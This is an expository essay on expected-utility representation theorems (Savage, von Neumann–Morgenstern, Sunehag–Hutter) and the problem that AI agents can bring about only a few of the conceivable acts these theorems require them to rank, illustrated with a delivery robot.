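# Incomplete option sets and expected utility for AI agents

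## Options, prospects and expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent, whether a person, a firm or a machine, should choose when it cannot be sure what its choices will lead to. The orthodox rule is to maximise expected utility. Under this rule, the agent assigns each possible result a number for how good it would be, weights each number by the probability of that result, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum. Representation theorems show that if an agent's ranking of alternatives satisfies certain conditions, called axioms, then some set of utilities and probabilities would produce the same ranking under this rule, even if the agent never calculates anything.

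The two classical theorems, one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) and one by Leonard Savage (1954), start from a ranking of far more alternatives than any agent can choose among. Savage's starts from a ranking of every conceivable way results could depend on the state of the world. A person or an AI system can bring about only a few of these. Decision theorists disagree about how much this matters.

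### States, outcomes and acts

A delivery robot has to carry one parcel across a town without knowing whether it will rain. A *state* is one way that everything the agent is uncertain about could turn out, and the two states here are rain and dry. An *outcome* is what the agent ends up with, described in every respect it cares about. The three outcomes here are that the parcel arrives on time, late, or damaged.

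Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics* (first edition 1954), drew this division between states and outcomes, which he called "consequences". He reasoned that there is no point in distinguishing two acts that have the same consequences in every state, so he identified an act with a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Any such function is a *conceivable act*, whether or not some action produces it. With three outcomes possible in the rain and three in the dry, the robot's problem contains 3 × 3 = 9 conceivable acts.

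The robot can take three routes. The park path is quick but uncovered, and rain ruins the parcel. The covered arcade keeps the parcel safe but is slow in any weather. The cycle lane is quick and empty when it rains, but on a dry day it fills with cyclists, who knock the robot over.

| Conceivable act | Rain | Dry | Action that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | on time | on time | none |
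| 2 | on time | late | none |
| 3 | on time | damaged | cycle lane |
| 4 | late | on time | none |
| 5 (constant) | late | late | covered arcade |
| 6 | late | damaged | none |
| 7 | damaged | on time | park path |
| 8 | damaged | late | none |
| 9 (constant) | damaged | damaged | none |

An *option* is a conceivable act or lottery that the agent can actually bring about, and the *option set* is all the options it has. The robot's option set contains acts 3, 5 and 7. A *constant act* gives the same outcome in every state. Taking the arcade is one of the three constant acts, but no route guarantees on-time delivery and none guarantees damage. An option that guarantees damage would be easy to add, since the robot could drive into the river, but one that guarantees on-time delivery would not be.

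A *lottery* is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 3/4 chance of "on time" and a 1/4 chance of "damaged". A *prospect* is any conceivable act or lottery that a preference could rank, whether or not it is available. The problem here is that some prospects are not options. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) introduces them as equivalents, which is harmless for most purposes but would hide this problem.

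The gap also arises for people, as in Savage's own first example. A cook takes over an omelet after someone else has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and the sixth egg may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. There are two states (good, rotten) and six different consequences, ranging from a six-egg omelet to no omelet and five good eggs destroyed. Assigning one of the six consequences to each state gives 6 × 6 = 36 conceivable acts. The cook has only three of these, and none is constant.

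### Von Neumann and Morgenstern: the probabilities are given

Suppose a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 1/4. Each route is then a lottery. The park path results in "on time" with probability 3/4 and "damaged" with probability 1/4. The cycle lane results in "on time" with probability 1/4 and "damaged" with probability 3/4. The arcade is certain to result in "late".

Lotteries let us measure how much better one outcome is than another. If *on time* has a utility of 1 and *damaged* a utility of 0, the utility of *late* is the probability *p* at which the robot is indifferent between *late* for certain and a lottery that yields *on time* with probability *p* and *damaged* otherwise. If *p* is 3/4, *late* has a utility of 3/4, which is three quarters of the way up from *damaged* to *on time*. The values 1 and 0 are conventional. If *on time* had a utility of 5 and *damaged* a utility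 of 1, *late* would have a utility of 4.

This assumes that the robot values a lottery at its expected utility. The theorem replaces that assumption with four axioms about preference. *A* ⪯ *B* means that the agent finds *B* at least as good as *A*, and *A* ~ *B* means that it is indifferent between them. Let *O* be a finite set of outcomes and *L* the set of lotteries over them. The lottery *pA* + (1−*p*)*C* leads to *A* with probability *p* and to *C* otherwise.

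- **Completeness.** The agent can compare any two lotteries. For every *A* and *B* in *L*, *A* ⪯ *B* or *B* ⪯ *A*.
- **Transitivity.** The ranking has no cycles of strict preference. For every *A*, *B* and *C* in *L*, if *A* ⪯ *B* and *B* ⪯ *C*, then *A* ⪯ *C*.
- **Continuity.** Some mixture of a worse and a better lottery is exactly as good as one in between. For every *A* ⪯ *B* ⪯ *C* in *L*, there is a *p* between 0 and 1 such that *pA* + (1−*p*)*C* ~ *B*.
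- **Independence.** Mixing the same third lottery into two others, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking as it was. For every *A*, *B* and *C* in *L* and every *p* above 0 and up to 1, *A* ⪯ *B* exactly when *pA* + (1−*p*)*C* ⪯ *pB* + (1−*p*)*C*.

The theorem states that preferences over *L* satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u* from outcomes to real numbers such that, for all *A* and *B* in *L*,

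*A* ⪯ *B* if and only if EU(*A*) ≤ EU(*B*), where EU(*A*) = Σ *p*(*x*) · *u*(*x*).

The sum runs over the outcomes *x*, and *p*(*x*) is the probability that *A* gives to *x*. The function *u* is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

All four axioms apply to every lottery in the set *L*, which must be closed under mixture, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its lotteries. Since an outcome that is certain also counts as a lottery, *L* contains every possible probability distribution over on time, late and damaged. There are infinitely many of these, but the robot has only three. If the robot can choose its route at random, with any odds, it can reach every mixture of its three lotteries. In a triangle with one outcome at each corner, these mixtures fill exactly half the area. The robot still can't guarantee being on time, because no mixture of routes gives it more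 than a 3/4 chance.

### Savage: the probabilities are derived

Most decisions come without a reliable forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must judge whether they apply to the day of her climb. Savage wanted a theorem for such agents that does not take probabilities as inputs. He starts with a set *S* of states, a set *O* of outcomes, and the set *F* of all functions from *S* to *O*, which he calls acts. He assumes that the agent has a preference ranking ⪯ over *F*. An *event* is a set of states. An event is *null* if the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event, which amounts to being certain that it will not happen.

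| Axiom | In plain words | What it ranges over |
|---|---|---|
| P1, ordering | The agent can compare any two acts, and its ranking is transitive. | every pair and every triple of acts in *F* |
| P2, sure-thing principle | Where two acts give the same outcome, it makes no difference to their ranking what that outcome is. | every event, and every four acts in *F* that match in the required way |
| P3, state neutrality | Learning that an event holds does not change which outcomes are better. | every pair of outcomes and every event that is not null |
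| P4 | Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize. | every pair of events and every two pairs of a better and a worse outcome |
| P5 | The agent is not indifferent between everything. | at least one pair of acts in *F* |
| P6, non-atomicity | If one act is better than another, changing either of them on a small enough event leaves it so. | every strictly ranked pair in *F*, every outcome, and some division of *S* into finitely many events |

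If preferences over *F* satisfy these axioms, and the outcomes are finite in number, then there is exactly one probability function *P* on events, and a utility function *u* that is unique except for zero and unit, such that for all *f* and *g* in *F*

*f* ⪯ *g* if and only if *U*(*f*) ≤ *U*(*g*), where *U*(*f*) = Σ *P*(*f* yields *x*) · *u*(*x*).

A ranking can fix an agent's probabilities. Suppose the robot's park path leads to "on time" if it is dry and "damaged" if it rains, while the cycle lane does the reverse. If the robot prefers "on time" to "damaged" and the park path to the cycle lane, it must think dry weather more likely than rain. Savage used this idea to define "more probable than". His definition requires a ranking of the outcomes themselves, which in his system is a ranking of constant acts, and the robot has neither the constant act that yields "on time" nor the one that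 yields "damaged".

Two of the axioms constrain how a theorist draws up the table. One is the sure-thing principle, which is plausible only if the agent's choice does not affect the probabilities of the states. Weather is a suitable state for an agent choosing a route, since the choice does not affect whether it rains. For someone deciding whether to give up smoking, life span is unsuitable because smoking affects it. The theorist would have to use something else as the state, such as how the smoker's body is disposed to react to tobacco.

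P6 requires events of arbitrarily small probability, which two states cannot provide. The usual remedy is to add coin tosses to the description of the world. If the robot watches three tosses before it sets out, there are 2 × 8 = 16 states and 3¹⁶ = 43,046,721 conceivable acts. If it can let its route depend on the coin, it has 3⁸ = 6,561 options. These are one in 6,561 of the conceivable acts, down from one in three with two states. P6 holds only when there are infinitely many states, so adding the states the theorem requires also widens the gap between what the robot can do and what it must rank.

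### The full domain

The six axioms are about *F*, the set of all functions from states to outcomes, so they assume without stating it that the agent ranks every such function. This *full-domain* assumption goes back to Savage's 1954 book, and the philosopher John Broome later named it the "rectangular field assumption". When Savage first uses *F* for acts, however, it denotes "the set of all acts available in a given situation". He remarks that this set has three elements in the omelet example, whereas the theorem needs a ranking of all 36 functions from states to outcomes.

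Some of the additional acts are simply unavailable to the agent. Others make no sense, and P3 tends to increase their number. P3 requires an outcome to be equally good in every state. If the robot's customers forgive lateness in the rain but resent it on dry days, the theorist has to split "late" into "late on a rainy day" and "late on a dry day". Splitting all three outcomes gives six outcomes and 36 functions. Of these, 27 assign at least one state an outcome that contradicts it, such as arrival on a dry day while it rains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as an internal tension in Savage's framework, because adding detail to the outcomes makes P3 more plausible but the full domain less plausible.

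Objections to the domain are separate from the better-known objections to the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais described choices in which many people violate independence and the sure-thing principle without seeming irrational, and people have argued over his examples since the 1950s. Someone who agrees with Savage about all of these examples can still doubt that an agent must rank 36 acts to cook an omelet.

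### Complete preferences and complete option sets

The word "complete" has two uses here that are easy to confuse. Preferences are complete if they compare every pair in their domain, however small the domain. An option set is complete if it contains every conceivable act. An agent can have complete preferences without a complete option set, or the reverse.

If the robot ranks the park path above the arcade and the arcade above the cycle lane, its preferences over its options are complete and transitive, even though six of the nine conceivable acts are missing from the option set. A complete and transitive ranking of finitely many things guarantees only an *ordinal* utility function, one whose numbers rise with the ranking, such as 3, 2 and 1 or 300, 2 and 1. Averages of these numbers are not meaningful, because changing the numbers while keeping their order can reverse which average is higher.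 For example, the average of 2 and 4 is higher than the average of 0 and 5, but replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the order of all four numbers and makes the second average higher. An expected-utility representation needs utilities whose averages are meaningful and probabilities to weight them by.

A second robot can bring about all nine acts but has only one principle for comparing them. It knows that on time is better than late and late is better than damaged, and it prefers one act to another only when the first is at least as good in both kinds of weather and better in at least one. Nine acts form 36 pairs. The principle ranks 27 of them but not the other nine, where one act does better in the rain and the other in the dry. This robot therefore has a complete option set but incomplete preferences. The pairs it cannot rank include all three formed by the park path, the arcade and the cycle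 lane, which are all the choices the first robot faces.

An agent's preferences are incomplete when it has no view on how some outcomes compare, such as whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers don't consider this irrational. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that the agent could fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other axioms. An option set, by contrast, is incomplete because of limits on what the agent can do, so reflecting on its values can't add a route that is quick and safe in all weathers.

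How much a missing act troubles the theory depends partly on what a preference is. Savage explained preference through choice. Loosely, an agent prefers *f* to *g* if it would decide on *f* when it had to choose between the two and could choose nothing else. He wanted decisions to determine preferences, at least in principle, and he distrusted introspection as a test. An observer can run his test on the park path and the arcade, but nobody can set up the choice it requires for delivery on time in all weathers. Most philosophers now treat a preference as a judgement that explains choices, and an agent can in principle make judgements about things it will never be offered. Even so, the theorems can require strange judgements. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) gives the example of a gamble that yields fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads.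 A coin toss cannot affect the weather in this way, so to rank the gamble a person has to imagine receiving a causally impossible offer.

The robot needs to rank only three options to pick a route, and its choices could reveal no more than that ranking. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes a ranking of every lottery over the robot's outcomes, and Savage's assumes a ranking of every function from states to outcomes. Does the robot need preferences among all those prospects before we can describe it as maximising expected utility?

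## The case for ranking every conceivable act

Savage knew that a person can normally choose from only a small part of all conceivable acts. Even so, *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) reports that he considered it reasonable to expect a rational agent to be able to compare any two hypothetical decisions.

One way to defend him is to treat preferences as dispositions. A lump of sugar is soluble even if it never touches water, and the delivery robot can likewise be disposed to choose guaranteed on-time delivery over the covered arcade even if it never faces that choice. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley (2015) takes a preference to be a judgement that one thing is better than another, all things considered, together with a disposition to choose it when both are available. A person may never act on such a disposition. She can prefer that her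 grandchildren have happy lives, though she will never get to choose whether they do. Bradley also points out that a definition in terms of choice applies to anything whose choices follow a pattern, including a machine, whatever its psychology.

A second defence is that the designer of a general-purpose agent doesn't know which jobs the agent will have to do, and so can't list in advance the comparisons it will have to make. Shuo Li, who has written about Savage's axioms on LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, argues that an artificial general intelligence should by definition be able to evaluate all acts. If the town roofed over the park path, delivery on time in any weather would become an option, and a sensible robot would take it without first having to develop a new preference.

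### What the extra acts are for

Savage's definition of "more probable than" depends on a ranking of outcomes, which constant acts supply. Without that ranking, someone who sees the robot take the park path instead of the cycle lane can explain the choice in two ways. The robot may think dry weather more likely and want its parcels to arrive on time, or it may think rain more likely and want them damaged.

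The full domain also helps to separate how probable a state is from how much the agent cares about what happens in it. Suppose the robot gives rain a probability of 1/4 and values "on time" at 1, "late" at 1/2 and "damaged" at 0. Each outcome contributes its utility multiplied by the probability of the state to the act's expected utility.

| Outcome | Contribution if it rains | Contribution if it is dry |
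|---|---|---|
| on time | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| late | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| damaged | 0 | 0 |

The expected utility of any of the nine conceivable acts is the sum of one entry from each column. The park path scores 0 + 3/4 = 3/4, the arcade 1/8 + 3/8 = 1/2, and the cycle lane 1/4 + 0 = 1/4.

A second robot gives rain a probability of 1/2 but cares three times as much about deliveries on dry days. For this robot, "on time" is worth 1/2 in the rain and 3/2 in the dry, "late" is worth 1/4 and 3/4, and "damaged" is worth 0 in both. Multiplying each value by the probability of 1/2 gives the same table as before, so the two robots rank all nine acts alike even though they assign rain different probabilities. The second robot has *state-dependent utility*, which means it values the same outcome differently in different states.

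The trick works for any probabilities. If *p* gives every state a positive probability and *q* does too, then

*p*(*s*) · *u*(*x*) = *q*(*s*) · [*p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*)] · *u*(*x*),

so an agent with probabilities *p* and utility *u* behaves just like one with probabilities *q* and a utility that varies from state to state. Savage's theorem nevertheless yields a single probability function because it considers only utilities that are the same in every state. Each entry in the dry column is three times the entry beside it. If the outcomes matter equally in both kinds of weather, dry weather must be three times as probable as rain.

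That inference works only if the same outcomes appear in both columns. Suppose the theorist splits every outcome by weather, as state neutrality can require, and admits only acts that make sense. Each outcome then occurs in only one state, so requiring it to have the same utility in every state has no effect. The best argument for constant acts is that without them, any probability of rain between 0 and 1 will fit the robot's preferences, however many of the remaining acts it ranks.

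They do not settle the matter entirely, though. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, stresses that the reweighting is possible even for preferences that satisfy all of Savage's axioms on the full domain. A theorist could describe all such agents as having the same probabilities and attribute every difference in their behaviour to state-dependent utility. Choices cannot even reveal which states an agent rules out, because a state with probability zero has the same effect on choice as a state in which the agent does not care what happens. Choices reveal more about utilities, since under every such redescription the agent ranks the outcomes and the differences between them in the same way in all states that matter to its choices.

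Baccelli shows that even more combinations of probabilities and utilities fit the same preferences if the agent may believe that its act affects the odds. Suppose an act yields 49, 25 or 1, depending on which of three states occurs. If the states have probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 and utility equals the number received, the act is worth exactly as much as 25 for certain. The same holds if the probabilities are 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35 and utility is the square root of the number, since the expected square root is then 5. An agent might use the second set of probabilities and utilities for this act and different ones for other acts, for instance because it expects extra effort to make good results more likely but less enjoyable. Its preferences could still satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

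The full domain makes the probabilities unique only if we assume that utility does not depend on the state or the act. This assumption is easier to accept for an agent whose designer has already assigned each result a numerical value.

### Accepting or rejecting every contract

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, take the rewards as given and derive the probabilities. Their agent will observe one of *m* events. A *contract* is a list of *m* real numbers, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₘ), and an agent that accepts it receives the reward *x*ⱼ if event *j* happens. Negative rewards are losses. The agent must judge every contract in **R**ᵐ, the set of all such lists, so this is a version of the full domain.

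Let *Z* be the set of contracts that the agent finds acceptable. Sunehag and Hutter call the agent rational if it satisfies four axioms.

1. Every contract is acceptable, rejectable, or both.
2. A contract *x* is acceptable exactly when its reverse, −*x*, is rejectable.
3. If *x* and *y* are acceptable, so is λ*x* + γ*y* for any numbers λ and γ that are not negative.
4. A contract that cannot lose is acceptable, and a contract that loses whatever happens is not.

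The agent finds *x* at least as good as *y* when it would accept the difference, *x* − *y*. The third axiom then makes its preferences transitive, because (*x* − *y*) + (*y* − *z*) = *x* − *z*.

Sunehag and Hutter prove from these axioms that there are non-negative numbers *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ such that the agent accepts *x* if Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is above zero and rejects it if the sum is below zero. Only one such list adds up to 1, and it gives the agent's probabilities.

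By the third axiom, *Z* is a convex cone, so it contains every sum and every positive multiple of its members. The rejectable contracts form its mirror image, −*Z*, and the two cones together fill the whole space. Their interiors cannot overlap. If a point *x* lay inside both, −*x* would too, and adding small regions around *x* and −*x* would show that *Z* contains a small ball around the origin. Scaling up the ball would make every contract acceptable, including those that always lose, which the fourth axiom forbids. Since the interiors are convex open sets that do not overlap, a flat boundary called a *hyperplane* separates them. It passes through the origin, and *Z* must contain everything on one side of it. The probabilities are the coordinates of the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane.

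If the only possibilities are rain and dry weather, the contracts are points in a plane and the boundary is a straight line. If the robot gives rain a probability of 1/4, it accepts a contract that pays *r* in the rain and *d* in the dry whenever *r* + 3*d* is positive. It will risk losing 2 in the rain to gain 1 in the dry, but not losing 4. A contract that loses exactly 3 in the rain for the same gain lies on the line, and the axioms don't determine whether the robot accepts it, rejects it or is indifferent.

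It matters that the robot has a view on every contract. Suppose we know only that it accepts the contract (−2, 1) and rejects (−4, 1). Accepting the first means that its probability of rain is at most 1/3, and rejecting the second means that it is at least 1/5. Each further answer can narrow this range, but a handful of answers will usually not reduce it to a single value.

The same large set of contracts also yields probabilities for agents that learn. In one of Sunehag and Hutter's examples, the agent bets on a pair of horse races. Its choices among contracts that pay nothing unless the first race had a particular result show how it would bet on the second race after seeing that result. Its conditional probabilities obey Bayes' rule. If the agent's actions can affect events, Sunehag and Hutter treat each action as leading to its own environment. When there are two actions, a rational agent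 with an opinion on every pair of contracts for the two environments has separate probabilities for each action.

Baccelli's problem still applies, because he extends it to any attempt to explain beliefs through bets, and Sunehag and Hutter describe their theory as a formal version of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti's betting approach. The probabilities in their theory are unique because one unit of reward has the same value in every event. A designer can stipulate this for the reward signal, but that does not settle whether a trained agent values reward that way.

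Their version of the full domain is less fanciful than Savage's because they interpret a contract as a task. A cleaning robot might receive positive rewards for collecting dust and a negative reward for falling down the stairs. A designer who cannot roof over the park path can still change the delivery robot's reward in each event. Requiring the agent to rank every contract amounts to requiring that it could respond coherently to any reward structure someone might give it.

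Sunehag and Hutter remark that an agent with a single task does not always need implicit probabilities. To choose between two pizza companies whose pizzas are equally good and equally expensive, it only needs to believe that one is more likely to deliver on time. The delivery robot is in a similar position. If "on time" is valued at 1 and "damaged" at 0, the robot should prefer the park path to the arcade when the probability of dry weather is higher than the utility of "late". It only needs to know which of the two is larger, not their exact values. The argument for the full domain is therefore much stronger for an agent that might receive any task than for one with a fixed job.

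Sunehag and Hutter then allow infinitely many events, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a contract is an infinite sequence of rewards. They use the Hahn-Banach theorem, a standard result of functional analysis, to guarantee a separating hyperplane in this infinite-dimensional space. The hyperplane corresponds to a continuous linear function *f* that gives each contract a value. The agent accepts contracts with a positive value and rejects those with a negative one.

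The theorem's conclusion about *f* is weaker when the set of contracts is larger. If the contracts are the sequences whose rewards tend to zero, *f* is an ordinary expected value, *f*(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and the probabilities are *countably additive*, meaning that the probability that one of an infinite series of mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. If every bounded sequence is a contract, the axioms guarantee only *finite additivity*, which is the same property for finitely many events. An agent could then value contracts by their long-run average reward. It would give each single event a probability of zero and see no value in a contract that pays a large reward for any of the first million events and nothing for the rest. To exclude such cases, Sunehag and Hutter add the condition that replacing all of a contract's rewards after the first *j* events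 with zeros should not change the agent's decision, once *j* is large enough.

### Acts that nobody could perform

The full domain also contains acts that would be impossible even if the park had a roof. These include the contradictory acts that appear when a theorist splits outcomes to satisfy state neutrality. Bradley's example is an act that yields "£100 when inflation is low" in states where inflation is high.

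The economist Robert Aumann raised an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage. As Bradley reports it, Savage replied by suggesting that a consequence is ultimately an experience, a state of the agent rather than of the world. This would make it easier to find outcomes with the same value in every state of the world, since one might enjoy an experience equally whatever caused it. He also said that the impossible acts "serve something like construction lines in geometry", and that an agent can say whether an act would be attractive without being able to perform it.

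Bradley finds neither part convincing. People generally prefer being amused to being sad, but not when a close friend has just died, so even the value of an experience depends on the state of the world. He answers the comparison with geometry by describing someone deciding whether to buy life insurance. Being paid while alive and being paid while dead are different outcomes, and the second cannot occur in any state in which the buyer is alive. Even if she could rank the two outcomes for the states in which she is alive, Bradley sees no reason why rationality should require her to rank them the same way for the states in which she is dead. He concludes that state neutrality is a rule for describing outcomes, not a requirement of rationality, and that even as such a rule it conflicts with the full domain.

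The defence by dispositions helps Savage with some of these acts. Guaranteed delivery on time is unavailable, but we can easily say what the robot would do if it were offered. Broome's gamble, in which a coin toss settles tomorrow's weather, is causally impossible, but a person can understand the offer and perhaps say whether she would take it. Arriving on a dry day while it rains is a contradiction, so the robot could never face that choice and has no disposition about it. A geometer can draw a construction line, but the robot has no way of forming the preference that the theorist needs here.

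Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, makes the same point about constant acts. If a state rules out an outcome, an act that yields the outcome in every state is metaphysically impossible. He then grants Savage all such acts and argues that the theorem would still deliver less than many philosophers hope, because it assigns probabilities only to events, which are sets of states. Whether the robot's parcel arrives on time in the rain depends on the route as well as the weather, so "the parcel arrives on time" is not a set of states and receives no probability. "The robot takes the park path" receives none either. Some philosophers reply that an agent has no degrees of belief about acts it is still deciding on. Elliott disagrees, and gives the example of being confident that one will eat dinner tomorrow. If he is right, even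 an agent that ranks every conceivable act has beliefs that Savage's theorem leaves out.

Some theorists, including Gaifman and Liu (2018) in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, have looked for systems with weaker requirements.

### How many acts there are to rank

Even where every act makes sense, the number of acts can be enormous. In a count associated with the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler, each state specifies which outcome every available action would lead to, so that the state settles everything relevant and the agent's choice does not affect it. With two buttons, A and B, and two outcomes, there are four states.

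| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press A | win | win | lose | lose |
| press B | win | lose | win | lose |

A conceivable act is any way of filling in a row. There are 2⁴ = 16 of these, and only two are buttons. In general, *n* actions and *m* outcomes give *m*ⁿ states, and *m* raised to the power *m*ⁿ conceivable acts. The delivery robot's three routes and three outcomes give 3³ = 27 states and 3²⁷ (about 7.6 trillion) conceivable acts, of which the robot can perform three.

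Adding options does not close the gap. A third button would create more states, because each state would also have to specify what that button does. With three buttons there are eight states and 2⁸ = 256 conceivable acts, so the agent gains one option but has 240 more acts to rank.

An agent that already has probabilities and utilities can easily rank all 7.6 trillion acts. It needs 26 numbers for the probabilities, since the 27th follows from the others, and one for the utility of the middle outcome. From these 27 numbers it can calculate the value of any act described to it, which is what Li wants of a general agent. A representation theorem instead starts from the ranking and derives the numbers. If an AI system computes expected utilities explicitly, the full domain is harmless, and the theorem adds little to what its designers already know. For any other system, the theorem assumes trillions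 of preferences that no one has observed and that the system may be unable to produce.

### Acts that tie with better ones

Another objection accepts the full domain but challenges its consequences. People often defend expected utility by arguing that other ways of choosing can lead an agent to take one act when another would have been better whatever happened. This defence relies on *dominance*, the principle that a rational agent prefers one act to another if it is at least as good in every state and better throughout some event that is not null. Li's forum post *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima* presents a theorem, which Li proved with Jingni Yang, that an agent obeying Savage's axioms must violate dominance if there is a countable infinity of states and the outcomes form a continuous range.

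The theorem uses a seventh axiom, P7, which Savage added to deal with acts that have infinitely many outcomes. Roughly, if an act is better than every outcome another act might yield, it is at least as good as that other act. For a simple version of the proof, let the outcomes be all sums from £0 to £2, let utility equal the number of pounds, and number the states 1, 2, 3 and so on without end.

1. Savage's axioms imply that every event of positive probability contains a smaller event with exactly half that probability. A single state has no smaller part except the empty event, so its probability must be zero.
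2. Any finite number of states together also have probability zero. The whole set of states has probability 1. This is consistent because Savage's axioms guarantee only finite additivity.
3. Let act *g* pay £1 in every state. Let act *f* pay £1 + 1/*n* in state *n*, so that it pays £2 in state 1, £1.50 in state 2, and so on. Act *f* pays more than *g* in every state.
4. Pick any whole number *N*. The first *N* states have probability zero and contribute nothing to the difference in expected utility. In every later state *f* pays less than 1/*N* more than *g*. The difference is therefore no greater than 1/*N*, and since *N* can be as large as we like, it is zero.

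The agent is indifferent between *f* and *g*, although *f* is better in every state. Li's proof covers other increasing utility functions by starting from a payment at which utility does not jump and choosing increases small enough that the gains in utility shrink to zero.

The shrinking gains are essential. If there are only finitely many outcomes, there is a smallest difference in utility, δ, between a better outcome and a worse one. An act that improves on another throughout an event of probability *P* then gains at least δ × *P* in expected utility, which is above zero whenever the event is not null. Li acknowledges that the better act must have infinitely many possible outcomes and credits Peter Wakker (1993) with a proof that dominance still holds for acts with finitely many. The problem therefore cannot arise for the delivery robot, which has three outcomes, or for any machine that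 stores the value of a result in a fixed number of bits. Li is disputing the argument that obeying the axioms protects an agent from dominated choices, and does not claim that physical AI systems face the problem.

Wakker's 1993 paper also showed that Savage's axioms usually conflict with a related principle, strict stochastic dominance, which compares the probabilities that two acts give to good results instead of comparing the acts state by state. Maxwell Stinchcombe (1997) gave one example of indifference between two acts, one of which is better in each of infinitely many states. The new theorem covers every preference ranking that satisfies Savage's axioms in the countable setting. For uncountably many states, the proof needs the axiom of constructibility, an assumption about which sets exist that is not part of standard set theory. The axiom guarantees that some event of positive probability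 divides into countably many null events. In the countable case, the single states already provide this division.

Li's forum post gives proof sketches and links to a fuller write-up. Li calls the mathematical claim precise but its implications for AI speculative. The countable argument is short enough for a reader to check. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, an abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, presents a similar result more cautiously. It describes the result as conditional, since restricting the acts, the outcomes or the states would block it, as would assuming countable additivity or an explicit dominance axiom. The practical damage is also limited. Li points out that a tie is not a money pump (a series of trades that leaves an agent with less than it started with), and that another party could exploit the indifference only under further assumptions.

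The usual repair is to require countable additivity. Suppose *f* is better than *g* throughout an event of positive probability. In each state of that event, *f*'s advantage in utility is more than 1/*n* for some whole number *n*. Countable additivity implies that for at least one *n*, the states where the advantage is more than 1/*n* have positive probability, so *f* has a higher expected utility than *g*. *On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the repair to C. Villegas, who in 1964 added a condition of monotone continuity to Savage's axioms. Under this condition, if no event in a growing series is more probable than an event *B*, then the union of the series is not more probable than *B* either.

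Savage knew about countable additivity but chose not to require it, partly because it prevents an agent from treating all the positive whole numbers as equally likely, which he thought many people find natural. He also wanted the full domain, in which every set of states counts as an event, as Liu explains in *Countable additivity, idealization, and conceptual realism*. A finitely additive probability can extend the ordinary notion of length to every set of points on a line, but Savage held that a countably additive one cannot. The repair therefore gives probabilities only to a restricted collection of events and admits only acts compatible with that collection. Li would like a general AI to evaluate all acts and regards this restriction as a real loss. Li also suspects that the full domain is mainly responsible for the conflict, but has not managed to separate its effect from that of Savage's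 other axioms.

An agent could also keep the full domain and break the ties. For an agent that values contracts by their long-run average reward, a contract that pays 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on ties with receiving nothing, because its average is zero. For infinite sequences, Sunehag and Hutter's fourth axiom forbids an agent to find a contract rejectable if it pays something in every event. Their example of a rational agent accepts every contract with an average of at least zero, but it breaks this axiom because it also accepts the reverse of this contract. Their theorem still holds, since it leaves open what an agent does with contracts on the hyperplane. An agent could accept this contract, refuse its reverse, and still have probabilities and expected values. Savage's system rules out such an agent, because his axiom P6 requires every strict preference to survive a change on a small enough event,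 and a preference that only breaks a tie will not survive even a slight loss on an event of positive probability.

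## The case for asking only that preferences can be extended

Savage's theorem assumes that an agent ranks every conceivable act, but a theory of rationality can require much less. On one influential view, an agent may rank only a handful of prospects, as long as some full ranking obeys the axioms and agrees with every comparison the agent does make. The agent need not hold that full ranking or know what it is. The philosopher James Joyce called this condition *coherent extendibility* in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), and Jeffrey had already defended the same idea in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. The condition fits ordinary choices, such as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, where someone who knows which of five objects she likes best has no need to rank the other four.

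The view relies on a distinction between axioms that express requirements of rationality and *structural* axioms, which the proof needs but which only describe how many acts or opinions there are. The philosopher Patrick Suppes counted only Savage's P5 and P6 as structural. Bradley reports that Joyce added completeness and the full domain, and agrees with Joyce that neither is a condition of rationality. The full domain requires an agent to have more judgements, whereas transitivity constrains how its judgements fit together.

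An agent whose preferences can be extended does not have to satisfy the structural axioms itself. The delivery robot distinguishes only two states, so it fails P6, but a theorist can embed its ranking in a larger one that includes endless coin tosses. The contradictory acts are also less troubling, because the robot never has to judge them. A dry-day arrival in the rain, for example, appears only in the theorist's larger ranking. Savage's comparison of such acts to construction lines suits this view better than his own theory, in which the agent has to rank them.

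Jeffrey draws a parallel with logic. A person's beliefs are consistent exactly when they could all belong to a complete and consistent description of the world, although nobody has such a description. De Finetti proved a counterpart for probability. Someone who assigns probabilities to a few sentences is safe from a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that together lose whatever happens, exactly when some probability function on all the sentences agrees with her assignments. Suppose she gives A a probability of 0.3 and B a probability of 0.8. She need not assign a probability to "A and B", but if she does, it must be at least 0.1, because her two numbers add up to 1.1, and at most 0.3, because "A and B" cannot be more probable than A. If she then discovers that A and B cannot both be true, she must change at least one of her original numbers.

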